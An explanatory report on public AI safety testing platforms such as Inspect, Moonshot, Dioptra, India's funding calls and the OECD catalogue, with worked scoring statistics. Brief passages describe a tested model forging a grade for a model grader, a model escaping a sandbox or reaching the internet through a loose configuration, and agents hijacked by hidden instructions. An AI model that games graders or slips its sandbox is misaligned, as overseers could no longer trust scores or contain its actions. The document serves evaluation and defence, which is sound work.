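# Public national platforms for sharing AI safety tools and benchmarks

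## What these platforms are and why governments build them

A public platform for AI safety is a website, code repository or software framework that a public body runs or funds to share software and tests for checking whether an AI system is safe. Anyone may use these tools, including a hospital choosing a chatbot, a start-up about to release one, or another government. The United Kingdom, India, Singapore and the United States each have at least one platform, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, keeps a list of tools from many places. Nearly all of this work dates from 2023 or later.

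In some countries the platform comes from an AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI systems and studies their risks. The UK set up its institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The US counterpart is part of NIST, the national standards agency, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Institutes and platforms don't always go together. An institute can test models for years without releasing any software, and India's portal belongs to the government's general AI programme.

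### Four things called a platform

The word "platform" covers four arrangements, which leave very different amounts of work to the user.

An evaluation framework is software that runs tests on a model and records the results. Users of UK AISI's Inspect, for example, install it, connect it to a model and choose which tests to run. Singapore's Moonshot and NIST's Dioptra are also evaluation frameworks. A repository stores tools for people to download, as India's AIKosh portal does with datasets and models. A catalogue, such as the OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI, describes tools and links to them but does not store them. A testing service runs the tests for the user. The European Union co-funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where specialists test companies' AI products for health care, farming, manufacturing and cities.

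The distinction between catalogues, frameworks and testing services matters when counting what platforms offer. A thousand catalogue entries are only descriptions, and some may point to software that nobody has updated in years. A framework counts as one item however many tests run on it. A testing service fits the definition of a public platform only loosely, because it carries out tests for users instead of sharing the tests themselves. Its capacity is therefore limited, unlike that of a download.

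The resources shared on these platforms also fall into four kinds: safety tools, datasets, benchmarks and models. A safety tool is software that tests an AI system for harmful or unreliable behaviour, or reduces such behaviour. A dataset is a collection of examples, such as two thousand requests for help with a crime. It becomes a benchmark when someone fixes the tasks and adds a scoring rule, so that people can compare different systems' results. A model is the trained system itself, and sharing it means publishing its weights, the values it learned in training. A model can also be a safety tool, because many of the filters that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs are small models.

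### The public-good argument

Why should a government give such things away? The usual answer comes from economics, and the fullest version for AI is a paper that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in March 2025. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, define a public good as something available to all that people can use without reducing its availability to others. Applied to safety tests, the argument has four steps:

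1. One user's use of a test does not reduce another's.
2. Whoever pays for the test cannot capture most of the benefit.
3. So the market supplies too little testing.
4. So the state should pay for it.

The paper supports the first three and says they give "an argument for enhanced public investment", but it does not recommend any specific policy. The fourth depends partly on reasoning that the paper does not provide.

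Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it leaves as much for the next. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson's 1954 theory of public expenditure, with national defence and street lighting among the standard examples. Copying a test is plainly non-rival, since the thousandth download requires nothing more from the author. This is less true of the work that supports the copy. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that hosting, curating and documenting a dataset take labour that could have been spent elsewhere, and Blomquist and colleagues likewise note that evaluation tools, unlike clean air, need people to maintain them.

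Public benchmarks can also suffer from contamination, in which the questions end up in a model's training data and the model scores well because it has already seen them. Unlike a street light, a benchmark can therefore become less useful as more people use it.

The claim about capturing the benefit holds for the safety that comes from testing, but not for the test itself. The owner of a test can easily exclude others by charging for it or never publishing it, which makes it what economists call a club good, like a streaming service or a toll road. Nobody can exclude others from the resulting safety. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a person does not have to pay to benefit from the safe operation of a system. Blomquist and colleagues also accept that the worldwide benefit may be open to all while the technical standards and other tools that produce it are not.

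Much of that benefit goes to people who are not the developers' customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps someone make intimate images of a person without their consent. The harm falls on the victim and does not appear in the developer's accounts. According to the report, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

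A made-up example shows why undersupply occurs. Suppose a good benchmark costs £1 million to write and twenty companies would each gain £200,000 from it. Their combined gain would be £4 million, but no single company will write it, since that company would lose £800,000 and each does best if another one pays. Blomquist and colleagues describe this free-riding among companies, research institutions and nations, and add that a firm that takes safety measures bears their costs directly. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not.

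Markets do reward safety to some extent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) reports it as generally accepted in law and economics that market forces give companies reasons to make products safe. The trouble starts when buyers cannot find out how likely a product is to fail, or how badly. I would expect... <br>

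## How a safety test is packaged so that others can run it

The public-good argument assumes that a test is easy to copy, but a copy is only useful if a stranger can run it and get a result that means the same thing. Besides the questions, the stranger needs to know how to put them to a model, how to mark the answers and which settings the author used. An evaluation framework keeps all of this together. UK AISI's Inspect is one such framework, and a simple test of 200 harmful requests, all of which the model ought to refuse, can show how it works.

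### Inspect, from question to log

The UK released Inspect on 10 May 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) named start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as the intended users. It also claimed that no state-backed body had previously released an AI safety testing platform for wider use.

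Inspect is a library for the Python programming language. According to its documentation from the UK AI Security Institute, a test (called a "task") has three parts: a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is a table with one row, called a sample, for each question. One column holds the prompt, and another holds either the right answer or guidance for marking. In a small computer security example, the guidance for a prompt about how to store passwords securely is "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". A refusal test usually has no separate right answer for each request, so its author writes one marking rule for the whole set.

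The solver puts the questions to the model. The simplest solver sends each prompt and collects the reply. Others also give the model a role, prompt it to reason step by step, or have it criticise and revise its own answer. In the security example, the solver prompts the model to act as a computer security expert and reply in a few words. Placing the same instruction before 200 harmful requests could easily change how many of them the model refuses, so the solver is part of the test, along with the questions.

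The scorer marks the answers. For multiple-choice questions it compares letters, and for short factual answers it can look for a fixed phrase. Refusals are harder, because a model can decline in hundreds of different ways, or apologise first and then comply. Test authors therefore often use a second model, the grader, and give it instructions on what counts as correct. The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* describes several settings that can change a score without any change to the questions:

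- If the user names no grader, the model under test grades its own answers. This is a poor arrangement for a safety test, since a model that fails to recognise a request as harmful may make the same mistake when it grades the reply.
- The grader runs at its provider's default temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. This is often 1.0, so borderline grades can change from one run to the next.
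- The grader normally sees the original question and the final answer. It sees the whole conversation only if the author asks for that.
- An author can allow partial credit, which is worth half a point.

Model grading also opens a way to cheat, because the grader reads the tested model's answer, which could contain a line that looks like a grade. Inspect's standard graders therefore accept only the last grade in the grader's output. They also put markers around the answer, with a random code that Inspect generates after the model has replied, so the model cannot forge them. However, the code makes every grading prompt different, so grading the same answers again may not give exactly the same grades.

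A packaged test also needs a rule for which answers count toward the score. Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, a wrong answer counts as zero, but Inspect leaves a sample out of the average when it cannot read the grader's verdict. If the model refuses 180 of the 200 requests and complies with 10, and the grader's output for the other 10 is unreadable, Inspect reports 180 out of 190, or 0.95. A framework that treated missing grades as failures would report 0.90 for the same answers.

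Most benchmarks measure ability, so when a scorer detects a refusal and labels it as "no answer", Inspect gives it zero by default. In a test of harmful requests, a refusal is the right answer, so the test's author has to write a scoring rule that gives credit for it.

Finally, Inspect writes a log of the run. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files*, the log contains the task, the model, the solvers and their settings, the overall results, any errors, and every sample with its input, output, target and score. If someone later corrects a score, perhaps because the grader had a bug, the log keeps the old value and can record who changed it and why. A separate command, documented in the institute's *inspect log*, exports a run's configuration from its log so that another team can start from the same settings. Resuming an interrupted run from its log executes code named in the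 log, so teams should do this only with logs they trust.

### Isolated environments for models that use tools

Some safety tests require the model to act. In a capture-the-flag test, a format from security competitions, the model gets access to a Linux machine and has to find a hidden piece of text. The model writes commands that a computer has to run. If that computer is the tester's own laptop, a bad command could delete files or attack someone else's server.

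Inspect runs these commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. The usual kind is a container, which the widely used program Docker creates. One round of the test goes like this:

1. The model replies with a request to run a command.
2. Inspect, which stays outside the sandbox, passes the command in.
3. The command runs there, and Inspect collects the output.
4. Inspect adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again.

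The rounds continue until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. In the documentation's version of the test, the model gets three attempts and the conversation can run to 30 messages. These limits are part of the test too, since a model that needs 40 messages to find the flag would fail with a limit of 30 but pass if allowed 40.

Every sample gets its own sandbox, so anything the model breaks in one does not affect the next. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Sandboxing*, Inspect's standard Docker configuration also cuts off network access. But test authors often write their own configuration file, for instance to add a second machine for the model to attack. That file replaces Inspect's configuration entirely, and Docker allows internet connections by default. If an author forgets to restore the restriction, the model can reach outside systems, or perhaps look up the answer.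 Even with the restriction, tools that work outside the sandbox, such as web search, can still go online.

Some tests need stronger isolation than others. According to the UK AI Security Institute's paper *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the main current concern is that models will damage infrastructure by accident, although the Institute also tests whether models can escape. Its guidance separates three kinds of restriction: which tools the model has, how well the sandbox protects the computer it runs on, and what the model can reach over the network. For high-risk tests, the Institute offers virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer and give stronger protection than containers. It has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) and the research organisations METR and Apollo Research adopt these sandboxes.

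The sandbox also affects whether others can repeat a result. Inspect's default container comes from a public image, which is a stored copy of a system with its software. The publisher may update that image under the same name, so an author who wants everyone to use the same software has to specify the image by its digest, a code that identifies one exact version.

### Inspect Evals and the current state of the software

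Users who have only a framework have to write every test themselves. Before 2024 many did, and organisations often wrote separate versions of the same benchmark. The UK AI Security Institute cited this duplication, and the lack of peer review that came with it, as reasons for starting Inspect Evals, a companion collection that lets people run a benchmark with a single command.

The collection began in May 2024 as a few examples. By May 2026 it contained more than 120 evaluations and more than 200 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. There are more tasks than evaluations because one evaluation can include several tasks. The ARC science questions, for example, are split into an easy task and a hard one. In November 2026 the Institute's documentation for Inspect listed "over 200" ready-made evaluations, a figure that probably either refers to tasks or includes evaluations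 added after May.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* includes many tests that aren't about safety, with large groups for coding, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. Its "Safeguards" group has tests of whether AI agents carry out malicious requests, whether hidden instructions can hijack them, and how much a model knows about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The knowledge test uses 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy. Another test combines 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that a model ought to answer. The safe prompts are needed because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the unsafe ones alone.

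Since 8 May 2026 the collection has taken no new test code. Authors keep their tests in their own repositories and submit a short file that points there. The reason was technical. Tests need particular versions of other software to give stable results, and with more than a hundred tests in one package those versions conflict. A listed test has to meet four requirements:

- It uses Inspect.
- It marks its tasks so that Inspect can find them.
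- It includes a standard file that describes the package and the software it needs.
- It fixes the versions of any outside material, such as datasets.

Running the whole collection takes a fairly large computer. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package page for the release of 23 November 2026, recommends 100 GB of free disk space. Most tests need 0.5 GB of memory, but some that use containers need up to 32 GB. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, maintains the collection, and the package is still in beta.

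Inspect changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists eleven releases in the 26 days to 31 October 2026, ending with version 0.3.287. Most of the changes are repairs that don't affect scores, but a few do affect them. The release of 6 October corrected two scorers that had given full marks whenever the right answer became blank after text clean-up. A release three days later changed the order of text and images in some prompts, with a warning that baselines "may shift on rerun". Anyone who compares a new score with an old one therefore needs to know which version of Inspect produced each.

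### Moonshot and Dioptra

Project Moonshot comes from the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) set up. It divides a test much as Inspect does, but uses cooking terms for some of the parts. The foundation's *Components of Moonshot* defines a recipe as a dataset combined with a metric (the scoring method) and, optionally, a prompt template that sets the wording around each question. A cookbook is a group of recipes. A connector links Moonshot to the system under test, which can be a bare model or a finished application such as a customer-service chatbot.

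The Foundation's worked example tests whether a system helps users obtain other people's data. One prompt contains the argument that security experts approve of guessing passwords, so it must be fine to guess one and open protected files. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judges whether the reply was acceptable. Moonshot calculates the share of refusals and converts it into a grade, with a score of 50% earning a C.

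The letter grades suit Moonshot's intended users, who include compliance teams and the owners of AI systems as well as developers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *aiverify-moonshot*. Users can work in a web browser, and they get a report with charts and a data file containing every prompt and response. The grades are coarse, however. In a sample recipe for toxic language, each letter covers about 20 points, from A for a toxicity score of 0–19 to E for 80–100. On a refusal scale with bands of that width, models that refused 81% and 99% of harmful requests would both get an A.

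Moonshot also supports red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. A user can send the same prompt to several applications at once, and attack modules can generate new prompts automatically. A later edition from IMDA fits into the automated pipelines that developers use to check and release software, so a company can repeat its safety tests whenever it changes an application. The datasets, metrics and connectors are in a separate repository from Moonshot's main program, so anyone who reports a Moonshot result should give the version of both.

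NIST's Dioptra grew out of research on attacks against machine-learning models, such as a sticker that makes an image classifier misread a road sign. NIST made a new version public in July 2024 and presents it as a way to carry out the measurement part of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. Users supply a model, data and plugins, which are Python functions that might load the data, apply an attack or calculate accuracy. They specify the order of these steps and the parameters in a file, and submit the job to a queue. Dioptra returns the measurements, any files the job produced and a record of the inputs, so users can repeat an experiment with one parameter changed. Its intended users include developers, buyers who want to check a product, outside auditors and researchers.

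The three frameworks therefore suit different jobs. A researcher who wants to see what an agent did over 200 steps would choose Inspect. A compliance officer who has never programmed could use Moonshot's web interface. Dioptra is best suited to measuring how much an attack reduces a classifier's accuracy.

### Moving a test to another framework

Inspect and Moonshot divide a test into similar parts, but the parts are not interchangeable. Moving the refusal test from one to the other would take the following work.

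| Part of the test | In Inspect | In Moonshot | Work needed to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Dataset | Dataset | Convert the format and rename the fields |
| Way of asking | Solver | Prompt template | Rewrite, unless the solver only sends the prompt |
| Marking | Scorer | Metric and grading scale | Rewrite, and copy the grader's instructions and settings |
| Link to the model | Model provider | Connector | Set up again |
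| Results | Log | Data file and report | Convert |

Mistakes can happen even in packaging the questions, which is the easy part. HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, stores each correct answer as a number starting from zero, but Inspect uses letters. Whoever packages the test has to add a line of code that turns 0 into A, 1 into B, and so on. If that line were off by one, the scorer would mark right answers as wrong, and the test would still run without an error message.

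Marking takes more care, because two scorers can mark the same answer to the same question differently. Suppose a mathematics benchmark has the answer 2x+3 and the model writes 3+2x. A scorer that compares text marks this wrong, while one that uses a grader to check whether the two expressions are equivalent marks it right.

Default settings make a test harder to move to another framework, because the test's configuration file may not record them. In lm-evaluation-harness, a framework from the research group EleutherAI, authors can specify a scorer in this file. If they don't, the framework chooses a default that fits the type of output. Anyone who moves such a test elsewhere has to work out which scorer the old framework used.

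Tests in which the model uses tools are the hardest to move to another framework. The files that describe a Docker container work outside Inspect, because Docker is a common standard. But the code that passes commands into the container, counts the attempts and determines when to stop is specific to Inspect, so it needs rewriting.

Adapters avoid some of this work. The Inspect Harbor package lets users run tests from another framework, Harbor, inside Inspect, including the coding benchmarks Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. Transluce's *Inspect* describes a converter that loads results from Inspect logs into Docent, an analysis tool. But each adapter connects only two programs, and someone has to update it when either one changes.

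Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, PyRIT, keeps track of scorers by giving each one an identity code. According to Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, PyRIT calculates the code from the scorer's complete configuration, including its prompts and the model behind it. Changing one sentence of the grader's instructions therefore produces a different scorer, and Microsoft records how accurate each scorer is. Someone moving a test from one framework to another could apply the same idea by running one model in both and comparing the marks answer by answer. Comparing only the totals is riskier because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

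### A worked example: 180 refusals out of 200

Suppose that a model refuses 180 of the 200 harmful requests, so that its refusal rate is 0.90. Another 200 requests of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different rate. The standard error estimates the size of this variation:

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 200) = 0.021

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.86 to 0.94. For scores that can only be 0 or 1, the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval instead, which stays reliable for small samples and for rates close to 0 or 1. Here it gives 0.85 to 0.93, so the choice of formula makes little difference.

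Both intervals assume that the requests are independent. If the author wrote 20 requests and reworded each ten times, the true uncertainty is greater. In the extreme case, where the model always treats all ten versions alike, the test effectively has only 20 questions and the standard error rises to 0.067. Inspect can account for these groups if the dataset records which requests belong together.

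A second model refuses 188 of the 200 requests, a rate of 0.94, which is 0.04 higher than the first model's. The standard error of that difference is 0.027. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z ≈ 1.5, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Two equally safe models would show a gap at least this large about one time in seven, so these totals are not enough to conclude that the second model is safer. If the rates stayed the same, the gap would pass the threshold at about 350 requests per model. A tester who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size would need roughly 720 requests per model.

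Checking the logs could settle the matter sooner. The calculation above treats the two sets of results as independent, but both models were given the same requests. Suppose the logs show that the second model refused every request the first one refused, plus eight more. If the models were equally safe, the chance that all eight disagreements would be refusals by the same model is 2 × 0.5⁸, or less than 1%. That would be fairly strong evidence of a difference, which the totals alone could not provide.

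So far the scorer has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that it recognises 95% of true refusals, and that it correctly labels 90% of the replies that are not refusals. The other 10% it counts as refusals by mistake. If r is the true refusal rate, the scorer will report

0.95r + 0.10(1 − r)

Setting this equal to the reported 0.90 and solving for r gives

r = (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94

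The first model actually refused about 188 requests, but the scorer missed about nine of those refusals and wrongly counted about one other response as a refusal. If a different team had tested the second model with a scorer that made no errors, its score of 0.94 would be correct. The two models would then be equally safe, and the whole gap between 0.90 and 0.94 would come from the scorers.

Correcting the refusal rate increases its standard error from 0.021 to 0.025, because the standard error has to be divided by 0.85 too. A larger problem is that the correction relies on the scorer's error rates, which someone has to estimate by marking answers by hand. If the scorer recognised 95 of 100 true refusals, its actual recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 0.99, and across that range the corrected refusal rate falls from 0.99 to 0.90. The error rates can also differ between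 models, for example if one declines in plain words and another changes the subject.

A safety test is reusable only if its questions are published with their scorer and settings. Two careful teams could put the same 200 requests to the same model and report scores of 0.90 and 0.94. To compare their results, they would need each other's solver, grader model, grading instructions, temperature, rules for missing grades and software versions, and preferably a set of hand-marked answers that shows how often each scorer is wrong. If the provider of a commercial grader model withdraws it, someone has to check the replacement against those hand-marked answers before comparing new scores with old ones.

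## How tools and benchmarks are chosen

Public platforms choose tools and tests in four main ways. A government can hold a competitive call and fund the winners, as India does. A catalogue's editors can check entries submitted by anyone, as the OECD's do. The maintainers of a code collection can review outside submissions, as those of Inspect Evals did until May 2026. Or a public body can choose a partner and ask it to build a particular test. Catalogue editors and code reviewers can usually examine a finished tool, but the judges of a call or a commission mostly have only a plan, so they have to rely more on what they know about the people who wrote it.

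### India's two calls for proposals

India's government calls this kind of competition an expression of interest. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) opened the first one on 22 December 2023 and closed it on 4 February 2024. In its *Call for Expression of Interest on Responsible AI*, MeitY said it would support ten projects of up to two years each. Applicants could choose from ten themes: machine unlearning (removing specific learned information from a trained model), synthetic data, fairness tools, bias mitigation, ethical frameworks, privacy, explainable AI, ethical certification, governance testing and algorithmic auditing. The ministry cited Singapore's AI Verify as a prominent example of governance testing.

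Universities and research institutes could apply if they already had a laboratory and relevant publications. A regular faculty member with experience in responsible AI had to lead the project. Start-ups needed two years of operation, at least 51% Indian ownership and no foreign parent company, while other companies needed five years of operation. The two-year rule excluded every start-up founded after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as many companies that specialise in testing chatbots were.

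A committee of experts assessed the proposals under five headings: fit with the call's aims, innovation and impact, collaboration, feasibility and budget, and measurable milestones. The call gave no weights for these headings, but the evaluation's stated focus was "the capability, track record, and capacity of the institutions". One collaboration question was whether the partners had worked together successfully before.

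The ministry chose eight of more than 2,000 proposals, an acceptance rate below 0.4%, according to *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (October 2024), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, News On AIR. It left two of the ten places empty. Each winner came from a different theme, so the committee may have wanted one project per theme and found nothing suitable for the other two.

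IndiaAI, the ministry's unit for the national AI programme, opened the second call on 10 December 2024. Indian academic institutions, research organisations, autonomous public bodies, start-ups and companies had until 9 February 2025 to apply. IndiaAI listed five themes: watermarking and labelling of AI-generated content, ethical frameworks, risk assessment and management, stress testing, and deepfake detection. ThePrint reported that applicants had to focus on solutions people could use.

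This call drew more than 400 proposals and produced five winners, according to the Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (7 October 2025). The acceptance rate was therefore below 1.25%. The table combines these five with the first call's eight, which the ministry (MeitY) listed for Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). IITs are public institutes of technology, and IIITs are public institutes of information technology.

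| Call | Theme | Project | Selected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Machine unlearning | Unlearning in generative foundation models | IIT Jodhpur |
| First | Synthetic data | Synthetic data and a framework for reducing bias | IIT Roorkee |
| First | Bias mitigation | Reducing bias in health care systems | National Institute of Technology Raipur |
| First | Explainable AI | Explainable, privacy-preserving AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
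| First | Privacy | Robust privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| First | Ethical certification | Tools for assessing a model's fairness | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
| First | Algorithm auditing | ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for participatory audits | Civic Data Labs |
| First | Governance testing | Track-LLM, on transparency and risk in language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Center |
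| Second | Deepfake detection | Saakshya, a multi-agent detection framework | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras |
| Second | Deepfake detection | AI Vishleshak, for audio-visual deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Directorate of Forensic Services of Himachal Pradesh |
| Second | Deepfake detection | Real-time detection of cloned voices | IIT Kharagpur |
| Second | Bias mitigation | Benchmark of gender bias in agricultural language models | Digital Futures Lab, Karya |
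| Second | Penetration testing | Anvil, for testing the security of generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad |

The second call's results only partly match its themes. Three of the five winners work on deepfake detection. The other two are listed under bias mitigation and penetration testing, neither of which was among IndiaAI's themes. Anvil arguably fits under stress testing and the gender-bias project under ethical frameworks, but the announcement does not explain the new headings. Watermarking and risk assessment seem to have no winner.

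The second call's committee had members from several sectors. The Press Information Bureau said the committee provided technical expertise for the evaluation, so it is unclear whether the committee or IndiaAI made the final choice. Neither announcement included scores, reasons for the decisions or the committee members' names, and the government does not appear to have published any of these since. Rejected applicants therefore cannot tell whether their project was weak, their budget was too high or their institution was too little known.

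### What winners get and owe

IndiaAI's *Call for Expression of Interest on Stress Testing Tool*, a separate call that was online by October 2025, explains more fully how IndiaAI now runs these competitions, though its rules may differ in places from those of the second call. Companies need only two years of operation instead of five, and the committee may ask shortlisted applicants to present their work. The call adds three judging criteria: technical soundness, whether the data fit the people who will use the tool, and the prospects for adoption. It also excludes concept notes without deployable software and benchmarks that others cannot reuse.

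A winner receives at most ₹1 crore (10 million rupees, a little over US$100,000) for one year. Winners cannot spend the grant on computers, and IndiaAI does not supply computing power. This favours applicants who already have computers, since stress testing a large model can require thousands of runs.

Winners must report progress at least every six months and submit audited accounts every year. They keep the intellectual property. However, public bodies can obtain a free licence for non-commercial use, and IndiaAI reserves the right to take ownership without compensation "in the interest of Indian sovereignty". These rules do not require winners to release their tools to the public, so a funded tool may never reach a public platform.

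### Do the calls favour known institutions?

Eleven of the 13 projects include an academic institution, and six include an IIT. IIT Jodhpur won in both rounds, and the Telecommunication Engineering Center, a government body, is a partner in three of the first eight projects. This could be a sign of bias, or these institutions may have written the best proposals. Finding out would require knowing how many proposals each kind of applicant submitted and how the committee scored them.

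The criteria favor known institutions, whether or not the committee intends this. A track record is reasonable evidence that a team can finish a project, and it is quick to check. The first call drew 2,000 proposals, so having three experts spend 20 minutes each on every proposal would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. A committee with less time would probably rely on institutions' reputations.

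At these acceptance rates, a rejection is weak evidence that a proposal was poor. If 40 of the 400 proposals in the second call were excellent, even a perfect committee would have rejected 35 of them, because only five could win. Small differences in score, or in the applicants' reputations, could then decide which five were funded.

### The OECD catalogue and popularity

Entries in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* do not compete for a fixed number of places. A tool's creator or a third party can submit it. Entries can be technical (such as software), procedural (such as guidelines) or educational (such as training courses). According to the catalogue, the OECD's secretariat vets submissions for accuracy and objectivity, but a disclaimer on the same page states that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the tools. The most likely explanation is that staff check the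 description of each tool but do not test the tool itself.

An accepted tool gets an entry with a link, and users can add accounts of their experience with it. The OECD invites updates in a biannual review and removes an entry that nobody has updated for two years.

The OECD added most of the technical tools through an automated process. It searches GitHub, a website where many programmers store their code, for AI-related projects and keeps the popular ones. It measures popularity by stars, which are users' bookmarks, and forks, which are copies that other people make to change the code. ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the tool's purpose, target users and the AI principle it serves, and the OECD reviews the result.

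The OECD gives two cut-offs. It says in one passage that most technical tools are in the 99th percentile for forks and stars, and in another that the automated search takes projects in the 90th percentile for each AI principle. Out of 10,000 projects, a 99th-percentile cut-off would keep about 100 and a 90th-percentile cut-off about 1,000. The OECD doesn't explain the difference. It may have calculated the figures on different groups of projects, or one of them may be out of date.

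Popularity is an imperfect stand-in for quality. When a tool has thousands of users, someone is more likely to notice a fault, and its developers have more reason to fix it. Popularity is also easy to measure, whereas nobody could read the code of every AI project on GitHub. But a star shows only that someone found a project interesting. That person may never have run it, and stars from five years ago count as much as those from last week. Faults also survive in widely used software, as they did in two of Inspect's scorers until October 2026. The OECD offers no evidence that the tools above its cut-off work better than those below it.

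A cut-off based on accumulated stars disadvantages new tools most. If the cut-off is 1,000 stars and a good new test gains ten a week, the test would take almost two years to qualify. By then, the models it was written for may no longer be in use.

Tests in small languages might never reach the threshold. If only 400 developers build software for a language, a test of harmful speech in that language could get a star from every one of them and still fall short. An English test could pass easily even if only a tenth of its potential users starred it. The catalogue would then list many tools for English, which already has the most, and few for the languages where developers most need help finding them.

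Authors can get around the threshold by using the open submission form, which has no popularity requirement. However, they have to know about the catalogue and apply, whereas the search adds popular projects without any action from their authors. Calculating percentiles within each language or year of release, much as the OECD already does for each AI principle, would partly address the problem.

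### How Inspect Evals reviewed new tests

Inspect Evals had stricter rules for new tests until May 2026, although anyone could contribute code. Its *Technical Contribution Guide* gives preference to established tests that are still hard for the best models, especially those that require a model to carry out a task. Tests should come from a major AI company, a credible academic group or a well-known safety organisation. The maintainers generally did not accept tests that an individual had designed alone and nobody had published or adopted.

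Most contributors were therefore rewriting other people's published benchmarks to run in Inspect. Some belonged to volunteer groups, which the maintainers Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe from experience in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. A project manager oversaw five to ten engineers for five weeks. Before coding, each engineer wrote a plan covering the test's scope, method and scoring, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. The volunteers also checked each other's code in pairs.

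By 2026 a complete submission contained a good deal more than code. Inspect Evals' *Benchmark Implementation Methodology* and Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* list these items:

- automatic tests of the code, covering the scorer and any tools the model uses
- a description of the data, its licence and the scoring, along with any departures from the original
- a table comparing the new scores with those in the paper
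- a report on whether the test measures what its name promises
- an analysis of what each model actually did, on up to 100 randomly chosen samples

An AI agent could prepare much of a submission. A human maintainer then read the code, asked for corrections and decided whether to add the test to the shared package. Once a test was added, the maintainers became responsible for its problems.

The main check on results was a comparison with the original paper. Contributors ran a leading model on the new version, and its score had to come within 5% of the paper's. Contributors had to investigate larger gaps, which Abbas and colleagues report were fairly common, often because settings such as the temperature were unpublished. When an agent failed every task, they had to read the logs, because the cause could be a broken tool rather than a hard test.

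Cost limited how much the comparison could show. The maintainers wanted contributors to run the whole dataset, but many could only afford a random part of it, either 10–20% of the questions or as many as $100 would buy. Suppose a paper reports a score of 70% and the contributor runs 100 questions from a much larger set. The standard error is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) = 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. If the rule means five percentage points either way, a perfectly faithful copy would fail about one time in four. A faulty copy, on which the same model would really score 62%, would pass about three times in ten. With 1,000 questions the faithful copy would almost never fail, and the faulty one would pass only about 3% of the time.

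Even a perfect match only shows that the new version behaves like the old one. If the original scorer marks some right answers as wrong, a faithful copy will do the same and produce the published score. Abbas and colleagues found bugs in original implementations, and they warn that a shared collection could spread such errors through the whole field. The validity report helps because its author has to look at the questions and scoring directly. But both the contributor and the maintainer could miss a problem that takes expert knowledge to see, such as a wrong answer in a chemistry test.

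### The register since May 2026

The maintainers gave up the old process partly because it took too much work. Inspect Evals describes a conflict between quality and access. Thorough checks slowed submissions, and the maintainers could not keep them up as the collection grew.

Anyone with a public GitHub repository can apply to the register, which only links to tests kept elsewhere. Software first checks the entry's format, including whether it points to one exact version of the code and whether its name is taken. Anthropic's model Claude then reviews each new entry. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, Claude checks that the test exists at the location given, has a dataset and a scorer, and is described accurately. It also looks for dangerous code, such as programs that steal passwords or run a model's commands outside a sandbox. Authors can appeal, and a maintainer can overrule Claude.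 Once an entry is accepted, the documentation shows users how to download and run the listed version, and the author has to submit an update when the code changes.

The process does not require a test's scores to match those in the paper. The old quality standards are now advisory, and the maintainers plan to show users which ones each test meets. Good tests from unknown researchers are far more likely to be included than before, but so are bad tests. Users now have to do some of the checking themselves, which a hospital choosing a chatbot is much less able to do than a research laboratory.

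### Asking a partner to build a test

When a public body needs a test that nobody has written, it can choose a supplier directly or keep a group of partners and divide the work among them. India has prepared for the second approach. In January 2025, the government announced its AI safety institute with what IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which universities and companies take on projects for a central body.

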